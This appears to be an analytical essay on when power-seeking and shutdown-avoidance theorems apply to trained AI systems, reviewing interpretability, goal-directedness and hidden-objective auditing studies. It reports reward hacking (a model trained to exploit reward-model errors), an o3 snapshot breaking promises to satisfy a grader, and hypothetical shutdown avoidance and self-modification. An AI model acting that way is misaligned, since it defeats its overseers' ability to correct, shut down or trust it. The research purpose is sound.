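An edit can redirect an agent without changing its objective. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023), Ulisse Mini and others studied a network that had learned to find cheese in mazes. They identified eleven channels that track where the cheese is, and could partly control where the agent went by editing them.

The agent uses an internal representation of the cheese's location. If we make it represent the cheese in the wrong place and it goes there, we have changed its model of the world rather than its objective. Similarly, a person who goes to the wrong address to buy bread still wants bread. To change the objective, we would have to leave the represented location of the cheese as it is and make the agent head for something else.

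Mini and others also concluded that the network pursues several goals depending on the context, and that its representations of them are redundant and spread out, so editing one representation may have only a partial effect. This description seems more accurate than saying the agent has one objective that we can find and replace.

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked for similar representations in OpenAI's language model GPT-OSS-20B. They gave the model a text map of a grid with walls and told it to reach a goal square. It chose a best move 97.3% of the time on 7×7 grids and 78.7% of the time on 15×15 grids. Rotating or reflecting a grid made no significant difference, so the model was not just following a habit such as "go right".

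A probe reconstructed the grid from the model's activations with about 70% accuracy. It usually placed the agent and the goal near their real positions, on average less than two squares away. Arghal and colleagues then tested whether the model's mistakes made sense given this imperfect decoded grid. Of the moves that were wrong on the real grid, 57.9% were right on the decoded one.

This suggests that many of the mistakes come from a poor representation of the grid rather than a failure to pursue the goal. But some moves would match an incorrect grid by luck, since two of the four moves are often equally good on an open grid. The figure fell to 37.4% in the densest mazes, which have no loops and so leave only one best move. Across all moves, the real grid also explained the model's choices slightly better than the decoded grid did.

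Another probe predicted the model's next moves all at once. It got the next move right 66.5% of the time from activations taken after the model had reasoned about the problem. From activations taken before the reasoning, it got the first five moves right 7.3% of the time, compared with 0.1% for random guessing. The model therefore represents something about its route, but the evidence that it represents a long plan is modest.

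The intervention results are weaker still. Arghal and colleagues copied in activations from grids where the agent or the goal was in a different place. This changed the model's choices only when they replaced the activations at every layer at once, either at the text of the grid or just before the model's answer. Replacing them at a single layer, at the positions they had probed, had no effect. They call the causal link an open question. They decoded a world model and a rough plan, but no score for different outcomes.

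Their behavioural tests also suggest that the instruction was not the only influence on the model. They placed a useless key in some grids, and the model picked it up in 17% of runs. When two paths were equally short, it took the one with a key 67.3% of the time. Perhaps it had learned from text about games that keys are useful. A probe that correctly locates the goal square would not reveal this attraction to keys.

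### Finding an objective that researchers put there

A method for finding objectives is easier to judge if we know the objective in advance. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and others trained a language model to have an objective they had chosen, which was to exploit errors in the reward models that companies use to rate a language model's answers. They first taught it about a list of supposed errors, such as giving higher ratings to recipes that contain chocolate, and then trained it to exploit some of them. It also began to exploit errors on the list that they had not rewarded it for exploiting.

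That generalisation is good evidence for a broad objective rather than a set of separate habits, because the aim of pleasing the reward model predicts the new behaviour and a habit of putting chocolate in recipes doesn't. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what it had learned, and three found the hidden objective. Their methods included searching the training data, tricking the model into revealing information, and using sparse autoencoders, which split a network's activations into features that people can often interpret.

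The experiment shows that investigators can sometimes discover an objective without a list of candidates. The teams inferred what the model was aiming for from several kinds of clue, but these do not establish that it scores possible answers and picks the best one. A representation of "things reward models like" could influence an answer without any search. The objective was also unusually easy to describe because the researchers had built it around a single idea, and ordinary training may not produce one as simple.

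### Search and coherence can come apart

The strict definition assumes that internal search and a coherent objective occur together. Hubinger and colleagues consider this reasonable, though they admit in a footnote that search may be neither necessary nor sufficient for a coherent objective.

An agent can behave coherently without searching. If it goes to A from any junction by following the signs, its policy is consistent, and we could predict its behaviour on a new road by assuming that it wants A. It might never represent B or C, let alone compare them. If we attributed objectives only to systems that search, we would miss this agent, even though it could cause as much trouble as one that considered B and rejected it.

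A network can also search without being coherent. Suppose it searches carefully at both junctions but uses a score that favours A at the left one and B at the right one. It passes the three-part test at each junction, but we can't describe its choices with a single ranking of endings. Or suppose a network contains a good route-finder and a set of habits that determine its destination. The search has an objective, "get to this square quickly", which changes whenever the habits set a different square as the destination.

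The maze network's several goals and the language model's attraction to keys suggest that this possibility is realistic. One could still combine such goals into a single objective by saying that the system wants cheese in some contexts and a particular corner in others. This would be informative if we could identify the contexts before seeing what the system does in them. If we have to add a new context each time the system surprises us, we are again fitting the objective to the behaviour.

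People who expect more capable systems to be more coherent can reasonably reply that habits that work in small mazes may fail on long and varied tasks, while a single search that can handle any layout will keep working. The Sokoban network supports part of this reply, since training gave it a planning method that it could apply to many levels. The researchers found the same basic mechanism in four other networks that they trained separately. But all of these networks have the same design and play the same game, in which the targets are always worth reaching, so we learn little from them about how a system would combine conflicting goals.

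### A represented objective does not make the policy optimal

We can test the claim that a system has an objective by looking inside the system. The claim could turn out to be false, because we might find no represented options, or find that changing their scores has no effect on what the system does. A robot that moves at random maximises its trivial utility function but contains no representation of it. Looking inside therefore answers the objection that we could attribute any objective to any system. But the substitution argument also needs the system's policy to be *optimal* for the objective, and finding the objective does not establish that.

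The Sokoban network shows how large the gap can be. It solves a zig-zag level on boards up to 15×15 but fails on larger ones, because the numbers that represent its plan fade as the path gets longer. When Taufeeque and colleagues multiplied the weights that maintain the plan by 1.2, the network solved the same kind of level on boards up to 25×25. This change did not give it a new objective. As far as the mechanism shows, its planning was already directed at connecting the boxes to the targets, but it failed when the paths were too long. They also found that moving the player by one square can change which plan the network chooses, for reasons unrelated to which plan is best.

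The chess network fails in another way, because it represents the winning line but a separate tendency overrides it. The same kind of override matters for shutdown. Suppose we open up a network in the four-ending environment, in the limit where delays don't matter, and find scores of 3 for A, 2 for O, 1 for B and 0 for C. An optimal policy for these scores continues to A. Suppose training also left the network with a habit of stopping when asked, which adds 2 to its tendency to switch off. When asked, the network switches off, because switching off gets 4 and continuing gets 3.

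We could count the habit as part of the objective and give O a score of 4. That would be right if the network treated switching off as a better result in general, which we could check by seeing whether it also chose O when nobody asked. If it didn't, the objective would have to depend on the request as well as the ending. We could keep adding whatever else affects the network's choices, such as the wording of the request or the presence of a key. The policy would fit the objective better each time, but only because the objective was turning into a list of the numbers that the network computes for its actions.

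## Checking the attributed objective against a theorem's premises

Suppose we have an objective that predicts more than the behaviour we inferred it from. A system always goes to ending A, "A is best" correctly predicted its choices at several new junctions, and someone has found a score for A inside the network that affects where it goes. Before we can apply an optimal-agent theorem to this system, we have to answer three questions:

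1. Does the objective belong to the class that the theorem covers?
2. Is the system's policy optimal for that objective?
3. Does the theorem's conclusion hold for every objective in the class, or only for most of them?

Good evidence that the system has the objective may not answer any of these.

### Objectives outside the class

The writing assistant learned to use either British or American spelling throughout a document. Turner and colleagues' theorems cover rewards that depend only on the current state, but this objective depends on how the document began. We can make it fit by treating the whole text so far as the state. The theorems also require a finite number of states, so we have to set a maximum document length. Each finished document then becomes an ending, like A, B or C.

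There are about 10⁴⁶⁹⁹ possible documents of 1,000 tokens, nearly all of them gibberish. Most ways of shuffling rewards among these documents and the "off" state make staying on optimal, as the theorem predicts, but only because most of them give the highest reward to some string of gibberish. The assistant's objective now belongs to the class, but almost none of the other objectives in the class resemble it.

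In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Christian Tarsney assigns utility to the final outcomes of a decision tree instead of adding up discounted rewards, so his results cover some objectives that Turner and colleagues' results do not. His results leave out agents that care about their own actions, such as an agent that dislikes seizing power even when power would help it. Tarsney suggests that this may not matter if we know nothing about the agent, because an aversion to seeking power is then no more likely than an attraction to it. But we usually know something about a trained system. If its developers penalised it for exceeding its authority, an aversion is more likely.

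### Objectives that reward drift

Everitt and colleagues' theorem about keeping an objective has the opposite problem. It covers almost any objective we attribute to a system, including that of a chess program that plays to win for a hundred moves and then plays to lose.

In a less extreme case, an agent goes through the four-ending environment repeatedly and can rewrite itself between runs. It has gone to A on each of the first 100 runs. One utility function that fits this record gives 1 for A on every run. Another gives 1 for A on the first 100 runs and 1 for B on every later run. Both satisfy the theorem's conditions. If the agent is optimal in the realistic sense, it will keep going to A if it has the first objective, but switch to B from run 101 onwards if it has the second. In the theorem's terms, that switch is not a change of objective.

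So the theorem gives us a reason to expect more trips to A only if we can exclude the second function on other grounds. Its complexity counts against it, because it has to specify when to change and what to change to. We could also look for something in the agent that counts runs, and edit the count to see whether the agent goes to B early. But we can't exclude every objective that depends on history. A chess tutor with a single sensible objective throughout might play to win until the pupil gets discouraged, then let the pupil win a game.

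The theorem also applies only to agents that Everitt and colleagues call realistic, which judge changes to themselves by their current utility function. A network that never had the chance to rewrite itself during training got no feedback on how it evaluates such changes. An earlier proof that an agent will not choose to change its utility function, in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011), adds the condition that the agent modifies itself only if it expects a strict improvement. A designer could reasonably build in this rule, since an agent has no reason to go to the effort otherwise, but a trained system may not follow it.

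### Nearly optimal policies

Suppose we know the objective gives a reward of 0.99 for ending switched off, 1 for ending at A, and 0 for ending at B or C. In the limit as γ approaches 1, the optimal policy continues to A, but a policy that switches off gets only 1% less return. So even if we established that a system achieves 99% of the best possible return, it might still do the opposite of what the theorem predicts.

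The percentage also depends on where we put zero. If we subtract 0.98 from every reward, the optimal policy stays the same, but O is now worth 0.01 and A 0.02, so a system that switches off goes from 99% optimal to 50% optimal.

Small errors matter less if we are asking about many objectives at once. Suppose the rewards of the four endings are independent random numbers between 0 and 1, and the system gets at least 1 − ε of the best possible return. It can then afford to switch off whenever O's reward is at least 1 − ε times the highest of the other three, which happens with probability

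1/4 + 3ε/4.

This probability is 25% for an exactly optimal system and 25.75% for one that may lose 1% of the return. It reaches 50% only when the system may lose a third of the return, and at that point we can no longer infer that the system continues for most rewards. Turner's expectation that his conclusions would hold despite some imperfection was therefore reasonable for an agent whose objective we don't know. It doesn't help when we know the objective and O is only slightly worse than the best option under it.

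A small shortfall from the best return can matter much more for theorems that guarantee an agent will keep its objective. The guarantee holds for an agent that achieves the best return, but *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (2020) shows that if an agent only has to come within ε of it, its behaviour can deteriorate at an exponential rate until its actions are as bad as possible. Suppose utilities are between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.9, so the best possible return is 10, and ε is 0.1, or 1% of that. The agent can play chess perfectly for 44 steps and then rewrite itself to lose on purpose for ever, because everything after step 44 is worth at most 10 × 0.9⁴⁴ ≈ 0.097 at the start. It can also plan to give up all future return after one particular observation, as long as that observation has a probability of about 1% or less.

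Because the agent discounts the distant future, it loses very little by its own standard. But people often include a discount rate only to make the mathematics work, and they still care how the agent behaves after step 44.

### The more an objective excludes, the harder it is to maximise

An agent has faced ten junctions, each offering the same three endings, A, B and C. It chose A at nine of them and B at one. If utility may depend only on the ending, only three of the 59,049 possible policies can be uniquely optimal, namely always choosing A, always choosing B and always choosing C. The claim that the agent has one of these policies is informative because it rules out all the others, but it is false because the agent chose both A and B. The agent still gets 90% of the best return if the reward is 1 for A and 0 for B and C, and the junctions are equally likely.

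Every limit on the allowed objectives involves the same tradeoff. The fewer policies count as optimal, the more we learn if a system's policy is one of them. But a real system has habits and makes mistakes, so its policy is also less likely to be one of them.

We could compromise by saying that the agent chooses the same ending everywhere with at most one exception. This is true of the agent, and it allows only 63 of the possible combinations, excluding more than 99.8%. It also helps predict what the agent will do at a typical junction. But we can't substitute it for optimality in a theorem about shutdown, because the one exception might be the decision to switch off. If that decision never came up in training, it is a likely place for an exception.

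### Replacing optimality with retargetability

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) avoids this tension by dropping the assumption of optimality. It covers any decision-making procedure with adjustable settings, such as a utility function or a training reward. The procedure is retargetable from one set of outcomes to another if, whenever it favours the first set, we can shuffle its settings so that it favours the second. If we can match each setting that favours the first set with n settings that favour the second, without using any setting twice, then at least n times as many of the shuffled settings favour the second set as the first.

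The argument is the same as for optimal agents, but it applies to very bad ones too. Suppose a procedure gives the four endings scores of 3, 2, 1 and 0 in some order:

| How the procedure chooses | Orders in which it is more likely to continue than to switch off |
|---|---|
| Takes the highest score | 18 of 24 |
| Takes the lowest score | 18 of 24 |
| Takes each ending with probability proportional to e^score | 18 of 24 |
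| Chooses an ending at random | 24 of 24 |
| Always switches off | 0 of 24 |

Only the last procedure isn't retargetable, because it switches off however the scores are shuffled. Turner and Tadepalli call a rule of this kind "stubborn" and use it to show what their theorem doesn't cover. The random procedure also ignores the scores, but it counts as retargetable because it never favours switching off.

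The theorem no longer requires a perfect agent, but retargetability is also a demanding premise. The network described earlier has a habit of stopping when asked, which adds 2 to its tendency to switch off. When asked, it switches off if O has the highest or second-highest score, which happens in 12 of the 24 orders. It continues in only 6, and the other 6 produce a tie. The habit has reversed which outcome is more common, although the network still takes the scores into account. Safety training may well produce such habits.

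What we shuffle also matters. Turner and Tadepalli discuss the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, in which the player starts on a platform and has five possible actions. Suppose the player can survive only by climbing down the ladder. If we retarget the player by shuffling rewards among its immediate actions, most settings favour one of the four fatal ones. Most settings favour the ladder if we instead shuffle rewards among later outcomes, because a living player can reach many more of them.

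A procedure also has to be competent enough for its settings to affect what it does. DQN, an early deep reinforcement-learning algorithm, did not explore well enough to leave the first room of the game, so no choice of rewards for the items elsewhere could get it to leave. An algorithm that explores further might stay because a key in the room is worth more than a sword outside it, and leave if we swap their values. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that better algorithms will generally be easier to retarget, because people want to train systems to do many different things.

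In their analysis of reinforcement learning, the settings are the training reward, and retargetability is a property of the training process. We therefore don't have to attribute an objective to the trained system, which avoids the vacuity objection. We could test the premise by training 24 systems in the four-ending environment, one for each order of the rewards, and counting how many continue. But a developer usually trains a system with one reward, and doesn't choose it at random. If 18 of our 24 systems continued, the developer still wouldn't know what to expect from a system trained with O at the top.

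### A learned objective is not a random draw

We have the same problem if we attribute an objective to the finished system. Suppose a system switches off at the start, and its policy is optimal for a ranking of the endings with no ties. O must be at the top of that ranking, so the ranking is one of the six exceptional orders. Continuing is optimal under the other 18, but that is irrelevant to what this system will do. If we know that O is not at the top, we can predict without counting orders that an optimal system will continue.

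The count is useful only while we are uncertain about O's place in the ranking. Even then, we should remove the orders that the evidence excludes:

| What we know about the ranking | Orders left | Orders that favour continuing |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 24 | 18 |
| A is above B and C | 8 | 6 |
| O is above A | 12 | 6 |
| O is above A and B | 8 | 2 |

If we learn only how a system ranks A, B and C, it stays on in three quarters of the remaining possible orders. Two comparisons that involve O, the outcome where it switches off, can reduce that share to one quarter. These shares treat the remaining orders as equally likely. If training instead gives each of the six orders with O at the top a probability of 15%, and divides the last 10% among the other 18, the system will switch off with a probability of 90%. We need the probability that training produces each kind of objective, and we can't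 find it by counting objectives.

Thorstad objects to Turner and colleagues that we can't directly learn how an agent will behave by counting what it would do with shuffled values, since it acts on the values it has. He also doubts that the count shows how easily the agent could have had other values. He would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her. If we add blackmail and murder to the list of outcomes and shuffle the values he places on them, most of the shuffled versions favour a crime. But the number of possible crimes did not make him much more likely to become a criminal. To know how easily an agent could have had different values, we have to know how it acquired them, and the theorem's model does not include learning.

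Thorstad also expects intelligent systems to learn reasonably good values from imperfect training, which is a separate and more doubtful empirical claim. The late snapshot of o3 presumably knew what a promise is, but it usually broke an explicit promise when it believed that the grader rewarded finishing the task. This suggests that we shouldn't infer a system's values from its understanding of morality. It isn't evidence against careful training, because the snapshot had received no safety training.

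Another of Thorstad's examples replaces the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states that the agent can never leave, where it does something harmless like counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, most reward functions favour going there. Similarly, if we replaced O with ten harmless endings, one of them would come first in 10 out of every 13 orders. Someone who trusts the count must accept this as an easy way to make most agents harmless. The obvious reply is that an intelligent agent would see that the ten endings are nearly the same and value them similarly. Thorstad has some sympathy with this reply, but it gives up the original argument, which relied on counting endings regardless of how an agent would see them.

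Even a random draw may not settle which option an agent prefers. Tarsney calls a utility function randomly generated if it comes from a distribution that treats all outcomes alike, excludes no utility function, and almost never makes every outcome equally good. He proves that in some choices, these conditions don't determine which option the agent is more likely to take. With four outcomes, his example works like this:

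| | Remove one outcome and draw from the other three | Raise one outcome to 1/2 and leave the others at 1/6 |
|---|---|---|
| Agent that likes every outcome but one | 1 | 5/6 |
| Agent that likes only one outcome | 1/3 | 1/2 |

The numbers are expected utilities for an agent that assigns 1 to outcomes it likes and 0 to the rest. An agent that is easy to please removes the bad outcome, while one that is hard to please raises the chance of the good one. Shuffling the outcomes never turns one kind of agent into the other, so we need to know which kind is more common. Tarsney thinks his results will be more informative about agents that have a chance of nearly absolute power, because almost any agent would value being able to bring about whatever it likes. He doesn't claim that real AI systems' goals will be close to random.

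*The Veto Variable* (2026) avoids the draw by arguing from the goal itself. For any goal that requires a system to run for some time, shutting the system down earlier means that it achieves less of the goal. But *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) points out that something can help with one of an agent's goals without helping with all of them taken together, so we would still need to know the agent's other goals and how much weight it gives them.

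### Objectives compatible with training

In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, Krakovna and Kramar (2023) include the effect of training in the calculation. They assume that the agent learns a reward function, which may differ from the training reward. Their "training-compatible goal set" contains every reward function for which the agent's behaviour in training is optimal. In CoinRun, the set includes rewards for reaching the coin and rewards for reaching the end of the level. Krakovna and Kramar also assume that training is equally likely to produce any goal in this set.

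The agent then arrives in a new state, from which it can't get back to any state that it visited in training. One action shuts it down. Shutdown gives its reward only once, whereas the agent can revisit some of the other new states and collect their rewards repeatedly. No reward is negative. If we use the four-ending environment as the new situation, the proof goes as follows:

1. Suppose shutting down is optimal for some goal in the set. If γ is high enough for repeated visits to A to count for more than a single visit, O must have a higher reward than A.
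2. Swap the rewards of O and A. The agent can now collect the higher reward again and again in A, so shutting down is no longer optimal.
3. Neither state appeared in training, so the new goal still fits the agent's training behaviour and belongs to the set.
4. Swap O with B, and then with C. Each swap moves O's high reward to a different place, so we get three different goals that favour continuing for each one that favours shutdown.

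If the agent can revisit n states in this way, at least n/(n + 1) of the training-compatible goals lead it to avoid shutdown. Here n is 3 whenever γ is above 1/2, so the share is at least three quarters and may be much higher. With γ = 0.9, shutting down is optimal only if O's reward is at least nine times that of the best other ending.

The result depends heavily on some of its assumptions. Krakovna and Kramar exclude negative rewards, which rules out agents whose rewards favour finishing as soon as possible. If every state, including O, has a reward of −1, an agent with γ = 0.9 gets −0.9 for shutting down and −9 for continuing, so it should shut down. The result also depends on the agent being cut off from its training states. If it had visited A in training, swapping A with O might change which behaviour was optimal in training, and we could count only B and C. And if the agent could have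 reached the new states during training, its failure to go there would be evidence about their rewards.

The proof also relies on states that the agent can revisit. If a language model's state is all the text so far, the model can never return to an earlier state, so n is 0. Krakovna said online that the paper was about standard reinforcement learning and wasn't meant to apply to language models.

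Turner agreed that the assumptions imply shutdown avoidance, but objected that they are unlikely to hold for real trained networks, even in standard reinforcement learning. His example was the maze network, which had trained in mazes where the cheese was always in the top-right corner region. A reward function compatible with this training can take any values in new mazes, so it might, for instance, reward the bottom-left square. Very few of these reward functions would reliably send the network to the cheese or the top-right corner, yet it tends to go to one or the other.

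We can put a rough number on this objection. If training picked the network's favourite square at random in each of ten new 100-square mazes, the chance that it would always be the square with the cheese is 1 in 10²⁰. Turner preferred the hypothesis that the network would be drawn to things that had regularly accompanied reward in training, which he had used to predict the network's behaviour before seeing it.

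Krakovna agreed that the random choice of goal was a strong assumption, and that we generally can't use the training-compatible set to predict how a network behaves in new situations. She replied that the paper makes only one prediction, about power-seeking, which may hold even if we can't predict anything else. She thought the argument would still work if the network learned several goals and pursued different ones in different situations. Turner still expected capable agents with many context-dependent goals to seek power, but didn't think the paper had given a valid argument for it.

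Turner's objection is strong. The three-quarters figure for shutdown relies on the same equal weighting that makes the network's interest in cheese seem extremely unlikely. If that weighting is wrong about cheese, we need another reason to believe its result about shutdown, and there may well be one. A network drawn to cheese and the top-right corner has no obvious attraction to an "off" state that resembles neither, so it will probably keep running. But this argument uses what we know about the network's particular objective instead of a count of possible objectives. It would lead to a different conclusion for a system that had often received reward for stopping.

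### The four limits and the three questions

For each limit, the table below applies the three questions to an objective that the limit does not rule out. The last column uses a theorem about most objectives, such as Turner and colleagues' result on shutdown.

| Limit on the objective | Does it belong to the theorem's class? | Is the policy optimal for it? | Does a theorem about most objectives predict what this system does? |
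|---|---|---|---|
| Utility may depend only on certain things, such as endings | Yes, if we choose a limit that matches the theorem | Only if the system is never inconsistent about those things | No, we also need the chance that training puts O at the top |
| The objective must be simple | Not necessarily, because a short rule can depend on history | Often not, and each exception we add makes the objective less simple | No, "O is best" is as short as "A is best" |
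| The objective must predict new behaviour | Only if we considered no objectives outside the class | Many inference methods assume it, so their fit is no evidence for it | No, but a test that offers switching off gives direct evidence |
| The system must represent the objective and use it to choose | It depends on whether the scores belong to states, endings or something else | Not necessarily, because habits and limited planning can override the scores | No, but O's score is direct evidence, if we can find it |
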